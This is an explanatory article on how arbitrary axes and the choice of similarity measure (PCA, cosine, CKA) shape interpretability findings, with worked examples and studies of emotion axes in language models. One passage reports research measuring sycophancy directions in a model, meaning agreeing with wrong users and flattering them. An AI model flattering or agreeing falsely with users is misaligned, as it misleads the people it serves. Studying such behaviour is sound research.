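# How arbitrary axes and the choice of similarity metric change interpretability results

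## What do axes and similarity scores measure in a neural network?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability research studies these numbers. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's aim as understanding what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, which takes more than watching its outputs.

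A large language model produces thousands of numbers for each word of text, so researchers summarise them. They pick out a few axes along which the numbers vary most, measure the angle between two directions, or compute one score for how alike two layers are. Every summary involves choices, and the network determines only some of them. Which choices are left to the researcher, and how much does a published number depend on them?

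### Activations, axes and changes of axes

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, researchers often take it from the residual stream, a running vector that each layer receives and adds its output to. Stacking one layer's activations for many inputs gives a table, called the layer's representation, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write it as a matrix *R* with *N* rows and *D* columns in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks.

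A row of *D* numbers is also a point in a space of *D* dimensions. The numbers are the point's coordinates along a set of axes, called the basis, and the same point has different coordinates in another basis. For example, in a layer with two coordinates, three inputs might land at A = (3, 1), B = (1, 1) and C = (3, 3). If the axes turn 45 degrees anticlockwise while the points stay fixed, the coordinates become roughly (2.83, −1.41) for A, (1.41, 0) for B and (4.24, 0) for C. A is still 2 away from both B and C, and the angles between the points, seen from the origin, are also unchanged. But the values on each axis are different. A and C tie on the old first axis, while on the new one C's value is 1.5 times A's, so a researcher who had named the first axis "sentiment" would now rank the three inputs differently.

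A turn like this is a rotation, a change from one set of perpendicular, unit-length axes to another. Here the term also includes reflections. In matrix form, a rotation is multiplication by a matrix *Q* with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*. An invertible linear map is any reversible linear change of coordinates, and it may stretch or shear the space. For example, doubling only the first coordinate moves A to (6, 1), B to (2, 1) and C to (6, 3). This loses no information, since halving the first coordinate restores the original points, but it leaves A twice as far from B as from C.

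These changes matter because the next layer can compensate for them. Suppose the next layer adds the two coordinates, so that point A yields 4. After the stretch, a layer with weights ½ and 1 gives the same output as the original for A and every other point. After the turn, weights √2 and 0 do too. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form. If a layer computes σ(*XW* + β) from activations *X*, replacing *X* by *XA* and *W* by *A*⁻¹*W* leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix *A*, because *A* and its inverse cancel. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) restates the standard point that adjacent weights can absorb any global rotation of the residual stream. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the network's behaviour alone which of these coordinate systems is the right one. Some layers do have special axes,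 though. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that an activation function that acts on each neuron separately treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions, which makes them a privileged basis.

### What researchers compute

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. It reduces thousands of coordinates to two or three that a person can plot and try to name. Barez and colleagues trace its use on neural networks to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network through the successive words of a sentence. A typical claim today is "PC1 is sentiment", where PC1 is the first principal component. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made a careful version of this claim about Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts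 and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They averaged activations over stories about each of 171 emotions and ran PCA on the resulting vectors. PC1 accounted for 26% of the variance and PC2 for 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human rating study, PC1 correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and PC2 at 0.66 with arousal (how intense it is). *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.90 between PC1 and valence over 21 combinations of model and stimuli, with a range of 0.47 to 0.98. However, each of those correlations rests on only six emotions, so it has to reach about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Correlations near the median are therefore decent evidence that PC1 tracks valence, while those near the bottom of the range provide hardly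 any. High variance along a direction also doesn't show that the network uses that direction for anything.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers use it to judge whether a model represents two concepts separately, usually by claiming that the two features are nearly orthogonal, since moving along one of two perpendicular directions doesn't change the value measured along the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared three behaviours this way: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and flattering the user. For each behaviour, the researchers subtracted the mean activation of examples without it from the mean of examples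 with it, then combined the resulting directions across nine datasets. Flattery stayed below a cosine of 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer. The two kinds of agreement started almost identical, at about 0.99 in early layers, and fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, before moving partly back together from layer 30. The researchers also added the directions to the model's activations and checked that each one changed mainly its own behaviour, because a model may not use two features independently even if they point in different directions.

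A similarity measure compares two whole representations, from two layers or two models, and returns one number. The most common in this literature is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced to neural networks. CKA compares how the inputs are arranged relative to one another in each representation, and a value of 1 means the arrangements are the same. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) explains that such a score is useful because two networks that learned the same computation separately may represent it in permuted or rotated coordinates, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss the match. However, the score does not show which features the two networks share.

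Claims such as "these two layers are 0.9 similar" also guide engineering. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a study of shrinking language models by merging their layers, counts a CKA of 0.8 or more as high similarity. Across thirteen models, it reports between 3.6 and 15.9 times as many highly similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. These ratios are weaker evidence than they appear because there are far more non-adjacent pairs to count. One of the models has 48 layers, which form 47 adjacent pairs and 1,081 non-adjacent ones, so the ratio would be 23 if every pair met the threshold. The reported ratio for that model is 4.35. More tellingly, when the same study cut a 28-layer model to 14 layers, grouping the layers by cosine similarity gave a better compressed model than grouping them by CKA.

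### Invariance and the nested classes of change

A similarity score is invariant to a class of transformations if applying any of them to the representations leaves the score unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues write this as *m*(*R*, *R*′) = *m*(φ(*R*), φ′(*R*′)), where *m* is the similarity measure and φ and φ′ are any two transformations from the class, which may be different. An invariant score therefore cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation in the class.

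Four classes matter most, and each contains the ones above it.

| Class of change | Example in two dimensions | Free numbers with *d* coordinates | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of coordinates | (3, 1) becomes (1, 3) | none, only *d*! orderings | distances, angles and the values themselves |
| Rotations | a 45-degree turn | *d*(*d* − 1)/2 | distances and angles |
| Rotations with uniform scaling | a turn, then doubling both coordinates | *d*(*d* − 1)/2 + 1 | angles and ratios of distances |
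| All invertible linear maps | doubling the first coordinate only | *d*² | straight lines and midpoints |

The third column indicates how much freedom each class allows. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, specifying a rotation takes about 8.4 million numbers, and specifying an invertible linear map takes about 16.8 million. Adding the same vector to every activation is another kind of change, which researchers usually remove beforehand by subtracting each coordinate's mean.

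Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not be invariant to all invertible linear maps, although the cancelling matrices above seem to support such invariance, since the output stays the same under any of these maps if the next layer adjusts. One of their reasons is a theorem. If a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, a score with this invariance gives the same value for every representation of full rank, meaning one in which no input's activation is a weighted sum of the others. For example, if two inputs in two dimensions have points that do not lie on one line through the origin, some invertible linear map carries them to any other such pair of points, so the score has to treat all these pairs as equal. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, such a score would carry no information about how the inputs are arranged.

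Their other reason is that stretching the activations changes what a network goes on to learn. Under gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights, a network learns faster along directions in which the data vary a lot. A rotation does not have this effect if the initial weights favour no direction. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a similarity score should be invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, but not to any broader class of transformations. Some evidence suggests that separately trained networks differ in roughly this way. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018), image networks with the same architecture and training data lined up well after a rotation.

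This is still a judgement about what matters, and the right answer can vary with the case. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Rotating those vectors would destroy the meaning their axes were built to have.

### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judge similarity measures by two criteria borrowed from statistics. A measure has specificity if it does not respond to unimportant changes, and sensitivity if it does respond to important ones. When they tested several measures on BERT, an early transformer language model, one popular measure lacked specificity and another lacked sensitivity.

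To test specificity, they compared copies of BERT that differed only in their random training seed. One measure was a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most correlated pairs of directions in two representations. By this measure, the seventh layers of two copies differed more than the seventh layer differed from any other layer in the same copy. To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and recorded when each measure showed a larger difference than it did between two seeds. CKA did so only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting sentiment from the layer had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

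Both tests require deciding which differences are real, and Ding and colleagues decide by function, meaning what a classifier can extract or how well the model performs. Their first intuition, that differences between seeds don't matter, proved too simple because some of them affect accuracy. Function is also a limited standard. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), pairs of representations that scored close to 1 on the paper's own measure almost always supported nearly equal accuracy, but so did many pairs with low scores. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks do different things, and a high score is only as reliable as the measure used, as the deletion test shows for CKA.

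The same two errors can arise within a single model, and it is sometimes hard to tell which has occurred. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) repeated the emotion analysis on two smaller open models. In one of them, Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation between PC1 and human valence ratings reached 0.79 on one set of stories, then fell to near zero by layer 18. Yet CKA between the emotion vectors of any two layers never dropped below 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the valence information survives and the axis carrying it shifts. That is plausible, because valence would disappear from PC1 if another contrast simply came to vary more. But CKA responds mainly to the largest components, so it could also have missed a real loss. Predicting the ratings from the first several components together, and testing the prediction on emotions left out of the fit, would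 help separate the two explanations.

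## When are the axes that PCA returns arbitrary?

PCA chooses its axes by variance alone. Variance determines a single set of axes in some datasets, but when many sets are equally good by this criterion, the software still returns just one of them.

### How PCA finds its axes

Climate scientists have used PCA since the 1940s, under the name of empirical orthogonal functions, and much of the practical advice about unstable axes comes from them. Hannachi, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2007), in *Empirical orthogonal functions and related techniques in atmospheric science*, set out the procedure:

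1. Subtract each coordinate's mean from the representation, which gives a centred matrix *X* with one row for each of *n* inputs.
2. Form the covariance matrix *S* = *X*ᵀ*X*/*n*. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the unit-length direction *u* with the largest variance, *u*ᵀ*Su*. At the maximum no small turn of *u* raises the variance, which happens only if *Su* = λ*u*. A vector with this property is an eigenvector of *S*, and the number λ is its eigenvalue, equal to the variance along *u*.
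4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The one with the largest is PC1, and the inputs' scores on it are *Xu*.

The three points from the previous section, A = (3, 1), B = (1, 1) and C = (3, 3), have variance 8/9 in each coordinate and covariance 4/9. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix lie along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4/3, and along (1, −1), with eigenvalue 4/9. PC1 therefore runs at 45 degrees and accounts for 75% of the variance. The scores on PC1 are −1.41 for B, 0 for A and 1.41 for C.

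Rotating the coordinate system turns the principal components along with the points, so the scores stay the same. But stretching an axis can change the scores. For example, doubling the first coordinate moves PC1 to about 17 degrees from the first axis, and A's score moves from halfway between B and C to 87% of the way from B to C. The next layer could undo the doubling, so we can't tell from the network's behaviour which PC1 is correct.

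### Distinct, equal and nearly equal eigenvalues

If an eigenvalue differs from all the others, the data determine its axis up to sign. Both *u* and −*u* satisfy the eigenvector equation, and software picks one. In *Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations*, Pinto and Dias (2026) call this ambiguity harmless for the geometry, since reversing an axis along with all the scores on it preserves every distance and angle. But a correlation of 0.8 between PC1 and human ratings could just as well have come out as −0.8, so anyone averaging such correlations over several models has to align the signs first.

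If two eigenvalues of the covariance matrix *S* are equal, the data determine only the plane that their eigenvectors span. Suppose *Su* = λ*u* and *Sv* = λ*v*. Then *S*(*au* + *bv*) = λ(*au* + *bv*) for any numbers *a* and *b*, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector with the same variance. For example, four inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have variance ½ in every direction. Software still returns two perpendicular axes for them, but which two depends on rounding and the algorithm, so a name for either axis would describe a result of those rather than a property of the data.

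The plane itself is a good object to study. If *Q* is the matrix whose columns are the plane's two axes, the subspace projector *P* = *QQ*ᵀ sends each activation to the nearest point in the plane. Turning the axes inside the plane replaces *Q* with *QH*, where *H* is a rotation. The projector stays the same, because *HH*ᵀ is the identity matrix and so (*QH*)(*QH*)ᵀ = *QHH*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ = *QQ*ᵀ. Where an input lands in the plane, how far it is from other inputs there, and how much variance the plane contains are therefore facts about the data, whereas an input's score on one axis depends on how the axes are turned.

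Exactly equal eigenvalues are rare in real data, but nearly equal ones cause a similar problem. If the first of the four points moves from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), PC1 is horizontal. If the third point moves from (0, 1) to (0, 1.1) instead, PC1 is vertical. The axis is unique in both cases, but shifts of only 0.1 in the data change its direction by 90 degrees.

### How far can a small error turn an axis?

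The Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, limits how far an axis can turn when the covariance matrix contains an error. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient version. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix, Σ̂ the one estimated from a sample, and θ the angle between the true and estimated versions of a principal component. Then

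sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / *g*

where ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest error in the variance along any direction, and *g* is the gap between the component's true eigenvalue and the nearest other one. In words, an axis is safe when the error is small compared with the gap.

*Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states the matching bound for the subspace of the first *d* components. Here *g* is the gap between the last eigenvalue inside the subspace and the first one outside, so near-ties inside the subspace do not weaken the bound. For example, if the eigenvalues are 3, 2.9 and 1 and the error is 0.1, the gap for PC1 is 0.1 and the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because a sine never exceeds 1. For the plane of PC1 and PC2, the gap is 1.9 and the bound is about 0.105, so the plane can tilt by at most about 6 degrees, but the axes can rotate freely within it.

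These are worst-case limits, so a large bound doesn't show that an axis has moved. But the worst case does occur in an example from Yu and colleagues, where an error just over half the gap between the two largest eigenvalues reverses their order and so turns the leading axis by 90 degrees.

### North's rule of thumb

To use the bound, a researcher needs some idea of how large the error is. Gerald North and colleagues published a rule of thumb for this in 1982, and climate scientists still use it. The sampling error of an eigenvalue is about

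δλ ≈ λ√(2/*n*)

where *n* is the number of independent observations. For *n* = 171, the number of emotions in the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the square root is 0.108, so each eigenvalue is uncertain by about 11%. Hannachi and colleagues call the resulting range a 95% confidence interval. However, the derivation by Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, shows that it is one standard deviation, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

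The usual test checks whether the error bars of neighbouring eigenvalues overlap. With 171 observations, a component with 10% of the variance has a range of 8.9% to 11.1%. The range of a neighbour with 9% overlaps this one, while the range of a neighbour with 8% falls just below it. To avoid overlap at this sample size, the smaller eigenvalue has to be below about 80% of the larger one. The two leading emotion components, with 26% and 15% of the variance, pass easily.

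Quadrelli and colleagues also estimate how far two neighbouring components rotate into each other. If *r* is the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger, the typical error in radians is √*r* / ((1 − *r*)√*n*). For *n* = 171 this gives:

| Smaller eigenvalue ÷ larger | Typical angle error | Error bars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6° | separate |
| 0.7 | 12° | separate |
| 0.8 | 20° | barely separate |
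| 0.9 | roughly 40°, where the formula is no longer accurate | overlapping |

A pair that barely passes the test may still be off by 20 degrees. Components after the first are also less certain than these figures suggest, because they can mix with neighbours on both sides. When the error bars of two components overlap, Gille's *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions* recommends treating them as a coupled pair, which may be meaningful even though the individual components are not. Quadrelli and colleagues add that an analysis that keeps only the first few components shouldn't split such a group.

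These error estimates assume independent observations. Quadrelli and colleagues had 168 winter months of weather data, but because successive months resemble each other, they counted them as about 150 independent observations in the lower atmosphere and about 110 in the stratosphere. A list of concepts is further from independent, because researchers choose the words and many are near-synonyms. If 171 emotion words carried only as much independent information as 60, the error would be 18% instead of 11%, and the smaller eigenvalue would have to be below about 69% of the larger. The 11% figure is therefore probably too optimistic. Since nobody knows how many independent observations a given list is worth, recomputing the components on resampled lists is a more direct check.

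A deeper problem is that the rule measures how far a sample's axes lie from those of its population, and a chosen list of words has no obvious population. Even with no sampling error, a different list could have different axes.

### Why a stable axis may still not be a concept

A component can also be arbitrary in the sense that the direction of greatest variance need not be the one a researcher wants to name. In *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) assume that the covariance matrix is known exactly, which removes sampling error, and show that individual components still don't generally match the separate processes that produced the data.

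Suppose two independent features of the input each push activations along their own direction, with equal strength, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. PC1 then lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, and PC2 measures the difference between them. The eigenvalues have a ratio of 3 to 1, so both axes are stable, but neither matches the direction of a feature. Monahan and colleagues describe a similar case in meteorology, where a jet stream varies in strength and latitude. When the changes in latitude dominate, the jet's score on PC1 is approximately its strength multiplied by its displacement, so the score mixes two quantities that a meteorologist would want to separate. Methods such as independent component analysis and varimax choose axes by criteria other than greatest variance, so they can return different axes from the same data.

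The leading components can also miss a feature altogether. *Cluster-Based Dimensionality Reduction by Nonparametric Distributional Screening* (Jha, Muralimohan and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which two groups of inputs differ in only one coordinate, while several other coordinates contain only noise of higher variance. Suppose the groups average +1 and −1 on the informative coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. That coordinate alone sorts about 98% of inputs correctly, and its total variance is 1.25. If two noise coordinates each have variance 2, PC1 and PC2 consist entirely of noise and sort the inputs no better than chance. Jha and colleagues don't claim that PCA usually fails this badly, but their example shows that a concept's absence from the first few components is weak evidence that it is absent from the network.

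Since variance decides, anything that changes the variance can turn the axes, including several routine choices:

- **Centring.** Without it, PC1 tends to point from the origin towards the average activation. For A, B and C, skipping this step moves PC1 from 45 degrees to 36, and the average lies at 35.5.
- **Rescaling.** Many analysts divide each coordinate by its standard deviation so that no coordinate dominates. This replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix, which generally has different eigenvectors.
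- **Outliers.** Variance depends on squared distances, so one extreme input can outweigh many ordinary ones. Take 100 inputs with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. A single extra input 20 units out along the second axis raises the variance there to about 4.9, and PC1 turns by 90 degrees.

The mix of inputs matters just as much. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, sentiment and formality, and a researcher runs PCA on four film reviews: a glowing one at (3, 0), a scathing one at (−3, 0), a neutral formal one at (0, 2) and a neutral slangy one at (0, −2). The variance is 4.5 for sentiment and 2 for formality, so PC1 is the sentiment axis. The researcher then adds three formal complaints, all at (−2, 2). The network and its activations for the original four reviews stay the same, but PC1 turns by 27 degrees and now runs from formal and negative to slangy and positive. The two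 neutral reviews had equal scores on the old PC1, but on the new one the slangy review scores 1.8 higher than the formal one, which is about a third of the distance between the glowing review and the scathing one.

Climate scientists have a similar problem with coordinates instead of inputs. Each point on their map grid is one coordinate, and a latitude-longitude grid has points closer together near the poles, so the polar regions count for too much. To correct this, Baldwin, Stephenson and Jolliffe, in *Spatial Weighting and Iterative Projection Methods for EOFs*, choose weights that make the resulting patterns independent of the grid. The most common weight is the square root of the cosine of latitude, according to the Climate Data Guide's *Empirical Orthogonal Function (EOF) Analysis and Rotated EOF Analysis*. This correction is possible because each grid cell covers a known area. Film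 reviews and emotion words have no agreed equivalent of area, so the best a researcher can do is state how the list was compiled and test whether a different list gives similar axes.

### Which claims can a PCA plot support?

Pinto and Dias turn these considerations into a test for individual claims about biplots, which are PCA plots that show the inputs as points and the original variables as arrows. Readers often take the angle between two arrows as a sign of how strongly the variables correlate. Pinto and Dias judge each claim separately because the same plot may support one claim and not another. To pass, a claim must meet three conditions.

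| Condition | What it requires | What it licenses | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alignment | PCA analysed variation on the scale that the claim is about | Statements about that scale, raw or standardised | Redo the analysis on the right scale, or reword the claim |
| Spectral identifiability | The eigenvalues single out the axis or subspace that the claim names | Statements about one axis if its eigenvalue is distinct, otherwise about the whole subspace | Replace the named axis with the subspace |
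| Projection adequacy | The plot preserves the relevant relationships within a tolerance set in advance | Reading those relationships off the plot | Show other components, report the error, or drop the claim |

Their examples use four variables with exactly known covariance matrices. In one, the variables are uncorrelated and have variances of 5, 20, 50 and 80. The eigenvalues are distinct, so PCA returns the four variables as its axes. Standardising the variables makes every variance 1, so the covariance matrix becomes the identity. The variance is then the same in every direction, and the axes PCA returns are arbitrary. A plot can show almost any angle between the arrows for two variables, even though their correlation is zero.

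In another example, the third and fourth variables have a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between their arrows. On the raw scale the eigenvalues are 100, 30, 20 and 5, so each axis is identifiable. After standardising they are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. PC1 and PC4 are identifiable, but PC2 and PC3 have equal eigenvalues, so any other pair of perpendicular axes in their plane would fit equally well. The usual plot of PC1 against PC2 shows the arrows of the two correlated variables at 0 degrees, as if the variables were identical, because the difference between them lies entirely along PC4. Showing the correct 60 degrees requires plotting PC1 against PC4, the component with the least variance, which most analysts would discard.

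Pinto and Dias acknowledge that the facts behind their conditions were already known. They add the requirement to check the conditions together for each claim. Their framework works with exact matrices, so in practice a researcher also has to estimate sampling error, for example with North's rule. The researcher must also use judgement to set the tolerance. Target alignment may be the hardest condition to meet in neural networks, because activations have no natural units. In biology, a researcher can often say whether a question concerns absolute or standardised measurements.

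A claim can also meet all three conditions and still give an axis the wrong name. The seven film reviews have eigenvalues of about 4.0 and 1.6, their plot omits nothing because the data have only two dimensions, and the analysis uses the raw scale throughout. PC1 is therefore well defined, and a researcher can correctly call it the direction of greatest variance among those reviews. But it would be wrong to call it the sentiment axis or the formality axis, because it blends the two.

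## How far can turning the axes change a reported correlation?

Researchers usually justify a name like "the sentiment axis" by reporting a correlation between the inputs' scores on the axis and an outside measurement, such as human ratings. Turning the axis changes the scores and therefore the correlation, and a short calculation shows how much the correlation can change.

### Correlation as a function of angle

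Suppose we rescale the inputs' scores on two principal components to have variance 1, giving *z*₁ and *z*₂. These are uncorrelated, as PC scores always are across the inputs used to fit the PCA. Let *y* be a human rating of the same inputs, also with variance 1, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be its correlations with *z*₁ and *z*₂.

If the first axis turns by an angle *t* towards the second, an input's new score is *z*₁ cos *t* + *z*₂ sin *t*. This score has variance cos² *t* + sin² *t* = 1, so its correlation with *y* equals its covariance with *y*:

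*r*(*t*) = *r*₁ cos *t* + *r*₂ sin *t*

The right-hand side also equals *R* cos(*t* − φ), where *R* = √(*r*₁² + *r*₂²) and φ is the direction of the point (*r*₁, *r*₂). The correlation therefore peaks at *R* when *t* = φ and is zero when the axis is perpendicular to that direction.

As an invented example, let *r*₁ = 0.75 and *r*₂ = 0.40. Then *R* = 0.85 and φ is about 28 degrees. Turning both axes together gives these correlations:

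| Turn | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| −62° | 0 | 0.85 |
| −17° | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0° | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 28° | 0.85 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.81 | −0.25 |

All five rows describe the same inputs, ratings and plane. But a researcher using the axes in the fourth row would report that the first component tracks the rating and the second is unrelated to it, while one using those in the first row would report the opposite. Apart from rounding, the squared correlations in each row add up to *R*², so turning the axes only changes how *R*² is divided between them. If the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, PCA could return any of these rows.

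With more components, the range of possible correlations is just as wide, but a low correlation becomes more likely. For *k* uncorrelated scores, *R*² is the sum of the *k* squared correlations, and an axis in a random direction typically has a correlation of about *R*/√*k*. With *R* = 0.85, that is 0.60 for two components and 0.27 for ten. A weak correlation with one component is therefore poor evidence that the representation lacks the information.

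### Components with unequal variance

PC scores normally keep their own variances, λ₁ and λ₂, which are the eigenvalues. The formula then becomes

*r*(*t*) = (*r*₁√λ₁ cos *t* + *r*₂√λ₂ sin *t*) / √(λ₁ cos² *t* + λ₂ sin² *t*)

where the denominator is the standard deviation of the new score. The strongest possible correlation is still *R*, but it occurs at a different angle. For example, with the same *r*₁ and *r*₂ and variances in the ratio 26 to 15, as for the two leading emotion components in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best axis lies at 35 degrees instead of 28. So a statement that someone turned the axes by 30 degrees is ambiguous unless it also specifies whether they rescaled the scores first.

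When the variances are unequal, the scores on the two axes are also generally correlated with each other after a turn, even though the axes are still perpendicular. In the example, the axis at right angles to the best one still correlates with the rating at about 0.22, and the two squared correlations no longer add up to *R*².

### A number that does not depend on the axes

*R* is the multiple correlation, which is the correlation between the rating and the best weighted sum of the scores. Any two axes that span the plane allow the same weighted sums, so stretching or skewing the axes doesn't change *R*. It measures how well a linear formula can recover the rating from the plane, whereas the correlation with PC1 also depends on where PC1 points.

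The multiple correlation *R* grows with every component a researcher adds, even if the ratings are random. With *n* inputs and *k* components, random ratings give an average *R*² of *k*/(*n* − 1). For 27 inputs and ten components, this is 0.38, which corresponds to an *R* of about 0.62. For 45 inputs and two components, it is only 0.045, which corresponds to an *R* of about 0.21. A reported *R* therefore needs a comparison with shuffled ratings or, better, a test on inputs left out of the fit.

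### A 45-degree dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how to turn the axes of emotion. James Russell's circumplex model (1980) arranges emotions in a circle, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. Belaref, Sadok and colleagues (2026) describe one of the experiments behind it in *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect*. Russell gave 36 undergraduates eight words, fixed "aroused" in the first position, and asked them to arrange the rest around a circle so that opposites faced each other and similar feelings were neighbours. He expected the order aroused, excited, pleased, contented, sleepy, depressed, miserable, distressed. Between 16 and 24 students put each of the seven free words in its expected place, and most of the other placements were off by one position.

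A circle has no natural pair of axes. Russell's axes run from miserable to pleased and from sleepy to aroused. The eight words are 45 degrees apart, so turning the axes by 45 degrees gives another pair with words at the ends, one running from depressed to excited and the other from contented to distressed. David Watson and Auke Tellegen argued in 1985 for dimensions close to these, which they called positive affect and negative affect.

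The choice of axes changes what a study appears to find. Suppose sleep quality correlates at 0.60 with valence and not at all with arousal (these numbers are invented). If the two dimensions have equal variance, sleep quality correlates at 0.42 with positive affect and −0.42 with negative affect. A psychologist using valence and arousal would report that sleep is related to one dimension of mood, while a psychologist using positive and negative affect would report that it is related to both. The multiple correlation is 0.60 either way, so we cannot use this data to choose between them.

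In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) similarly turned the axes used to describe the meaning of words in general. They started with about 20,000 English words and phrases that people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance (how far a word suggests being in control). Valence and dominance correlated at 0.49, although many researchers treat the three dimensions as independent. To find uncorrelated axes, they used singular value decomposition, which is equivalent to PCA here. They named the first axis goodness (55.6% of the variance) and the second aggression (35.3%). Turning these two by 45 degrees gave another pair, which they named power and danger.

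Turning the axes 45 degrees brought back a correlation of −0.22 between the power and danger scores. This is the amount expected from the unequal variances of goodness and aggression, whose difference divided by their sum is 20.3/90.9. Other correlations change more. A rating identical to goodness would correlate at 1 with goodness and 0 with aggression, but at 0.78 with power and −0.78 with danger.

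Dodds and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring power and danger:

- **Extreme words.** The words with the most extreme meanings lie close to these axes. "Success" scores 0.76 on power and −0.05 on danger, while "murderer" scores 0.08 and 0.68.
- **Word use.** They weighted words by frequency in seven collections of text, including Jane Austen's novels, Wikipedia and Twitter. Usage leaned clearly towards safety, with little or no lean on the power axis. On the goodness and aggression axes, the same lean appears as two separate biases.

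The second reason is better because it uses a fact that isn't in the ratings. It shows that one direction in the plane conveniently summarises how people use words. But a different direction might suit another question better, such as which words people remember, and Dodds and colleagues recommend keeping both pairs of axes.

The danger axis is close to Watson and Tellegen's negative affect. It is roughly arousal minus valence, with weights of 0.69 on arousal and −0.72 on valence, and dominance hardly contributes.

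### Emotion axes in language models

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used Russell's axes as its reference. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of the 171 emotions, about 205,000 stories in all. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so that the resulting vectors would not just reflect one word. They then built the vectors in four steps:

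1. Average the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token (a token is a word or part of one), by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over all the stories for an emotion.
3. Subtract the mean across all the emotions.
4. Remove the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, taking enough of them to cover half the variance there.

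The last step could turn the axes, since it deletes any differences between emotions along the removed directions. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also held without this step.

The correlations of 0.81 between PC1 and valence and 0.66 between PC2 and arousal are lower limits on how well the plane of these two components can recover each rating. With 45 emotions, both are far above what random ratings would produce.

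The arousal figure depends more on the axes. Sofroniew and colleagues say that arousal occupies a mix of PC2 and PC3 that varies by layer. Yet when they computed the cosines between all pairs of emotion vectors at 14 layers, the pattern was similar from the early-middle layers to the late ones. These cosines don't depend on the axes, so the components probably turn while the arrangement of the emotions stays roughly the same. As with CKA in Gemma-4-E4B, though, the largest contrasts dominate this comparison and could hide a change in arousal.

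Even a modest turn would change how a researcher names the second axis. Suppose valence correlates only with PC1 and arousal only with PC2, at the published values. If both axes turn by 20 degrees, the formula for unequal variances gives a correlation of 0.78 between valence and the first axis, almost the same as before. But the second axis now correlates at 0.60 with arousal and −0.35 with valence. It runs from calm, pleasant emotions to agitated, unpleasant ones, and a researcher reading the words at its ends might call it hostility.

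In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined several principal components instead of relying on single ones. Using a large set of labelled texts, they built a vector for each of 27 emotions by subtracting the average activation for neutral texts from the average for that emotion. They also asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words, then predicted these ratings from the leading PC scores using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The fitted weights define one axis for valence and one for arousal.

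In Llama 3.1-8B, PC1 alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89, and the regression on the leading components raised this to 0.97. For arousal, the best single component reached only 0.54, while the regression reached 0.87. Squared correlations add across components, so reaching 0.87 takes at least three components when none exceeds 0.54. Measured by squared correlation, the best single component captured less than half as much of arousal as the regression did. The regression gave similar correlations for arousal in two Qwen3 models, at 0.79 and 0.81.

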